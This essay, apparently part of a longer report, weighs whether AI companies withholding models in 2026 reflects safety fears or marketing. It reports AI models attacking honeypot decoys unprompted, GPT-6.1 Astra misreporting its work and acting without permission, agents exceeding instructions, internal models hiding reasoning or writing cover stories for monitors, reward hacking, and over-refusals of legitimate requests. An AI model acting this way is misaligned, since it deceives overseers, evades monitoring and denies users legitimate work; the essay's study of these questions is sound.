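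OpenAI warned that criminals might use Astra to break into systems, and that Astra might do so without being asked. OpenAI tested for the second danger with honeypots, decoys that a model can attack instead of doing its assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

A perfect record in a test can still hide a small rate of misbehaviour. If a model attacked decoys 3% of the time, its chance of getting through 100 independent tests without attacking any would be:

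0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Even 100 tests without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would matter a great deal for a model that performs millions of tasks. OpenAI therefore also used software to monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorized.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the launch on 3 September. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI aimed this restriction mainly at misuse and relied on training and monitoring to deal with what Astra might do by itself.

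OpenAI had adopted the framework before it built Astra, so its caution is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, which no earlier rule required. But OpenAI gave a news outlet the first news of the delay, and then launched the model with a slogan about AGI. A "critical" rating is a warning, but customers also learn from it that no earlier OpenAI model was as capable.

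The delay lasted several weeks, and OpenAI published no estimate of its cost. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and a large training run for future versions of Astra did not resume until 28 August. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic introduced new versions of its models at about the same time and said some users would see roughly 60% fewer security interruptions. A company interested only in sales would have tried to avoid making its product more annoying while its main competitor was reducing interruptions.

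### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. It wrote better than its predecessors and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

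But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model's behaviour had become worse. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

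The two faults are worse together. A user can often undo an unauthorized action if the model reports it, but if the model gives a false account, the user won't know that anything needs fixing. The faults may also be related to the model's strengths. Jain said that it had become more persistent, and a persistent agent may be more inclined to work around a restriction.

This explanation is harder to read as advertising than the ones for GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic had in effect told customers that those models were too good at something. Now OpenAI admitted that its new model was less honest than the one it already sold, and few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI also said that the new model was more capable and that it expected future models to be more capable still, but it could have said both without revealing the deception.

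Ordinary quality control explains the decision almost as well as fear of serious harm. A software company may postpone a faulty product to avoid complaints and lawsuits, and OpenAI had particular reason to avoid another scandal. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting government websites without authorization. News of the shelved model broke the day before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was to address its developer conference and its president was to attend a White House meeting on AI. The timing was convenient for a company that wanted to look responsible, but it is unclear whether OpenAI chose it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision only after the Journal's story, but Jain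 had given the Journal an interview, so OpenAI knew the story was coming.

OpenAI lost whatever the better model would have earned, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. In November, less than two months after shelving the better model, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it probably lost much less than the headlines about a scrapped model suggested.

### What outside experts wanted

Experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had made it. The Science Media Centre, a British organization that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, collected several responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had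 not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release over failed safety tests. But he said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and asked for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause. So for GPT-6.2 Astra, better scores on the tests its predecessor failed would be weaker evidence of honesty than good results on tests OpenAI had not used in training.

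Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* in the newsletter Transformer, credited OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection holds even if OpenAI was sincere, because a company free to shelve a model on its own judgement is equally free to release one. An independent body with access to the test results could check both decisions and would make the company's motives matter less. Barez pointed out the difficulty of arranging such outside evaluation without the companies shaping the rules for their own benefit.

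### What anonymous employees said

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

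The sources described two technical problems. The first is that training may reward cheating. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training software rewards the ones that pass a test, which may include cheating. Researchers have tried to detect this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The second problem is that, according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is true, it weakens the evidence from alignment tests, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently afterwards.

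Anonymous employees are in some respects better witnesses than a press office. They get no public credit for what they say and may lose their jobs if their employer identifies them. Several also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, a message a company would be unlikely to plant. But the claim that unreleased models are far more powerful than anything on sale is flattering, and a company could easily be happy to see it in print.

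Two dozen sources can't show how common the view is. If two companies employed 10,000 people between them and only 1% wanted to keep the best models private, a reporter could still find 100 people to interview. Those who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think everything is going well. The sources may not be independent either. People who work together hear the same stories and read the same internal messages, so many of the sources could be repeating the same few facts.

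The report is reasonable evidence that at least some of the people who build these models sincerely fear them. It is much weaker evidence of the motives of the executives who decide on releases, and the sources suspected those executives of caring more about money. Executives might also hold back a model partly because they fear losing worried researchers to a competitor. A private message in which an executive stopped a profitable release and gave the reasons would be much stronger evidence of those motives than the opinions of two dozen employees.

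### The danger inside the company

Keeping a model from customers doesn't protect outsiders when the danger comes from the model itself. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Mills reports that some people have proposed keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only products that draw on them, which would not remove this danger.

In some ways a model can do harm more easily inside the company that developed it than outside. In its April risk report, Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview, which it was keeping from the general public but using heavily itself. It described how a model with wide access to an organization's systems could tamper with them or manipulate decisions. Such a model might, for example, alter the results of safety research, which could make a later model look safer than it was.

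Internal use reduces some risks. Criminals can't send the model requests, fewer copies run at once, and the company can watch all of them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company isolated Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything the models did, including their reasoning. A model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. But *Path to Astra* states that unauthorized actions are a danger during internal development as well as after public release.

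Critics also object that using a withheld model internally gives the company an advantage. The company loses sales, but it may develop the next model faster if the withheld one writes code and produces training data for it. Competitors, meanwhile, can't buy access to the withheld model or train their own on its answers. In August, when OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not, a commentator who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it did not pause internally. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Model 2 speeds up its work, but the company describes the model as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks.

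Anthropic has conceded the first objection. Its spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

A pause in training or internal use is better evidence of fear than a decision not to sell, because a company that pauses gives up the model's private benefits as well as its sales and delays its next model. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are therefore better evidence of what it believed than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the August pause days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow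 down, so the pause also made OpenAI look like the more careful of the two.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Besides withholding models, the companies did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

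The danger here was again what people might do, and secrecy was a good way to reduce it. Replacing weak cryptography means changing a great many systems, which takes much longer than fixing an ordinary software flaw. The remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own move several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. If they had published the methods in December, attackers could have started work long before most defenders were ready.

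Anthropic had published less dangerous findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a better way to attack a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic therefore published impressive findings that were harmless but withheld others that concerned cryptography people rely on. This suggests that it made the December decision because of the danger, although the government's advice may have been enough by itself.

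Outsiders could easily check some of the July results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone could run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret keys. Outsiders could not check the December findings this way. The companies could have published hashes of their methods, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Mythos Preview found, but their statement included none.

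US government agencies supplied some confirmation instead, though their statements differed in tone. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), three US agencies said on 2 December that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. One of the three, the National Security Agency, called them "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. The two descriptions are compatible if an attack is possible but still difficult or expensive, though neither notice gave enough detail to tell whether this was the case.

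The government took the weaknesses seriously enough to call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. But it had learned of the weaknesses from the companies and worked closely with them on the disclosure, so its statements are not a fully independent check. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 had no comparable support in February 2019.

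## Whether withholding brings attention and money

The publicity reading assumes that a company gains something by withholding a model. Critics have suggested that people may want a product more because they can't have it, and that a company also tells customers and investors its model is powerful when it calls the model dangerous.

### Scarcity

A commentary on Claude Mythos Preview on The Lowdown Blog (2026) called the restriction clever marketing, because "Nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding." Psychologists have tested this idea on ordinary goods. In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (Worchel, Lee and Adewole, 1975), 146 students tasted a chocolate chip cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. Some students saw the same jar throughout. For others, a second experimenter came in and swapped a jar of ten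 for a jar of two. He said either that he had taken the wrong jar by accident or that his own participants had eaten more than expected. The students then rated how much they would like to eat more, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all).

| What the student saw | Average rating (lower means they wanted more) |
|---|---|
| Ten cookies throughout | 5.6 |
| Two cookies throughout | 4.2 |
| Ten cookies, then two because of an accident | 3.5 |
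| Ten cookies, then two because others had eaten so many | 2.6 |

Students also thought the newly scarce cookies should cost more. But they didn't think the scarce cookies tasted any better.

Across many experiments the effect is smaller. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, cite a 1991 analysis that found a correlation of 0.12 between a product's scarcity and how much people valued it, which means scarcity accounted for between 1% and 2% of the differences in value. Barton and her co-authors combined 416 measurements from 131 newer studies and found that the effect depends on what causes the shortage. Shortages caused by other buyers work best for practical products, while limits set by the seller work best for experiences, such as concerts. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, by Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, found that people are more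 likely to buy when demand has caused the shortage than when the seller has restricted supply.

This research predicts only a modest effect from withholding Mythos Preview, because most companies buy language models for practical work and Anthropic itself restricted the supply. A company trying to exploit scarcity would probably do better to announce that it had more customers than it could serve. That would have been fairly accurate for Anthropic in April 2026, when it was short of computers.

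The experiments also measured how much people wanted the scarce product itself, while most customers who read about Mythos Preview could buy only Anthropic's other models. The experiments don't show that a shortage of one product leads people to buy more of the seller's other products. Scarcity might instead have increased demand for Claude Fable 5, the later public version. But business customers can test a model on their own work before they commit to it, and the students' taste ratings of the cookies suggest that scarcity raises people's desire for a product more than their opinion of its quality.

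### The warning as an advertisement

Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, described the second mechanism in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, shortly after OpenAI announced the model. According to this theory, journalists would write more about the model if they could present it as dangerous. The coverage would make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable. Because OpenAI was still a non-profit, it could also expect more donations.

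The historian of technology Lee Vinsel made a broader argument about hype in a 2021 essay. He used "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated account of its product but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful. Critics who warn that social media companies can control people's minds, for example, are repeating what those companies tell advertisers. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, but the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar argument to the AI industry in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They think people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world both overestimate its power. By this argument, a company that warns about its own model would benefit whether the public felt hope or fear.

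The best reply to the hype critics is that a claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. Their argument was strong against GPT-2, because OpenAI had issued its warning before testing it, but weaker against Mythos Preview, because Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws that the model found. By November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and it had become hard to argue that the companies were inventing their models' power. Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too strong to release"), reports that some people still saw the warnings as familiar boasting. Liu suggests that companies would regain more trust by opening up their research than by issuing more warnings.

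Lowe gave a similar answer in 2019. He had interned at OpenAI and knew some of the researchers, so he found it easy to believe that they cared about misuse. But he admitted that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it. He thought the issues deserved attention even if the company was mainly after money or hype.

### How much attention the warnings brought

OpenAI and Anthropic both got attention. CSET observed that the decision to withhold GPT-2 drew more attention than the model itself. The Lowdown Blog cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was the main topic of conversation at the 2026 HumanX AI conference in San Francisco.

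It is less clear how much of this attention came from withholding the models. OpenAI had briefed journalists on GPT-2 under an embargo, which would have brought coverage of an ordinary release too. GPT-3 became famous without a warning in the headlines, after early users posted demonstrations. Researchers could measure the effect of withholding by comparing the number of news stories and online searches in the weeks after each announcement with the numbers for equally capable models that companies did not withhold. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for GPT-2 or Mythos Preview. The count for Mythos Preview would need to start before the announcement, because Fortune had reported on Anthropic's leaked drafts a few weeks earlier.

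Share prices would be another useful measure. Economists often estimate an announcement's effect by comparing the company's share price afterwards with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. They can't do this for GPT-2 or Mythos Preview, because neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in April 2026 had publicly traded shares. Anthropic's shares had been trading for about two weeks when it and OpenAI issued their joint statement on cryptography on 5 December. But that was a Saturday, when the stock market was closed, and US agencies had announced the discovery three days earlier.

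### Revenue and valuation around April 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose very quickly in 2026, but the rise began before the Mythos announcement. The usual measure for a fast-growing company is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. On 10 April, three days after the announcement, Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported a run rate of $30 billion and a rise of 58% in March alone. By the start of June, it had reached $47 billion, according to Particle News. That is a further 57% in about two months, or roughly 25% a month:

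(47 / 30)^(1/2) ≈ 1.25

Revenue therefore grew more slowly after the announcement than in the month before it. This doesn't prove the announcement had no effect, since growth might have slowed even more without it, and a shortage of computers may have kept Anthropic from serving every customer who wanted to pay. But the figures don't show the jump one would expect if the warning had been a great advertisement.

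Anthropic's valuation also rose. In late May, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). It went public in November at $83 a share, and the price closed just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

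| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Valuation | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| Late May | $47 billion | $965 billion | 21 |
| 19 November | about $68 billion (third-quarter revenue times four) | $1.3 trillion | 19 |

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, but revenue grew faster, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue in May than before the Mythos Preview announcement. The valuation can seem to have doubled within weeks because of the announcement, since the $380 billion figure that journalists quoted in April dated from February. The price investors pay per dollar of revenue usually falls as a company grows, and the publicity may have slowed that fall.

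The revenue growth has ordinary explanations. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had 54% of the market for coding tools sold to companies, and PitchBook's analysts thought customers would find it hard to switch. Investors would also have paid more for Anthropic once it had built a model as strong as Mythos Preview, even if it had announced the model without a warning.

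The best evidence that withholding brings a gain is about reputation. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was great brand-building as well as a responsible safety measure. He said that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". These executives help decide which software large companies may use, so their good opinion could be worth a lot of money. But the free access and the help with repairs may have won them over more than the restriction did.

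### What caution cost

Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of Mythos Preview, although the shortage of computers would have limited those sales anyway. The losses were easier to see once Fable 5 was on sale. Axios reported that customers complained about its price, its data-sharing terms and its refusal of legitimate requests. The refusals, at least, were a direct result of the safeguards.

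Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a reputation for having dangerously powerful models did not protect Anthropic's sales when a competitor offered something customers liked better.

Frightening claims can also invite regulation. The US government kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 19 days. At a run rate of $47 billion, the company's entire revenue over that period would have been about $2.4 billion, and it lost only the part that came from those two new models. The longer-term damage could be greater. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought that anyone who spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect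 the government to take an interest. He warned that shutdown orders would discourage research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions. Foreign customers might also turn to suppliers in their own countries.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic's warning led to the June order. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using its products, arose instead because the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

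### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October under the Securities Act of 1933, which required it to describe its business and the risks to it before selling shares. Investors can sue under that law if such a document misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company runs much less legal risk when it exaggerates in a blog post. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic and had helped it stand out, whereas the warnings in the filing carried legal liability.

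The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are afraid, because a company may lose a lawsuit if it omits a risk but has little to fear from listing a disaster that never happens.

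Statements about past events are stronger evidence because investors could show if they were false. Anthropic wrote that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Such a delay costs a company far more than a warning does, so the disclosure is better evidence of concern about security than general warnings are.

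Anthropic was less definite about withholding models. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, it told investors that its staff examine every model before release for abilities that could help hackers, and that it may delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use depending on the results. This wording does not commit the company to any of these steps. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, asks whether anyone could insist on a delay that made the company miss its revenue target. He proposes that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. A company that had set money aside for such a delay would be more believable when it promised to wait.

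Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company also thought its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". These statements don't fit the idea that caution is free advertising. But a risk section lists possible harms to the business, so it can't show whether Anthropic expected the benefits to be larger than those harms.

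The rest of the prospectus is more revealing because a company uses it to attract buyers. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and had tried to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. If Anthropic's leaders had believed that alarming claims made the company more valuable, they would have had good reason to include more of them in a document that helped raise about $81 billion. But they may have thought that fear impresses journalists and customers but worries shareholders.

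### A benefit is not an aim

Anthropic's leaders expect safety to help the business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in a September essay that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes. Sam Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" would be easier to believe if the marketing had clearly worked, but even a large gain would not prove it. A restaurant that closes for a day because of a suspected gas leak might get sympathetic press coverage and be full the following week, whether or not the owner had really smelled gas.

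A rise in sales after a company withholds a model is almost no evidence of its motive. Customers and investors respond to what they hear about the model, and they would hear much the same thing whether the company was sincere or seeking publicity, so sales are about equally likely to rise in either case. A fall in sales would not clear the company of seeking publicity either, since advertising often fails. Better evidence would be an internal sales forecast or a message from before the announcement that shows what the company expected to gain when it made the decision.
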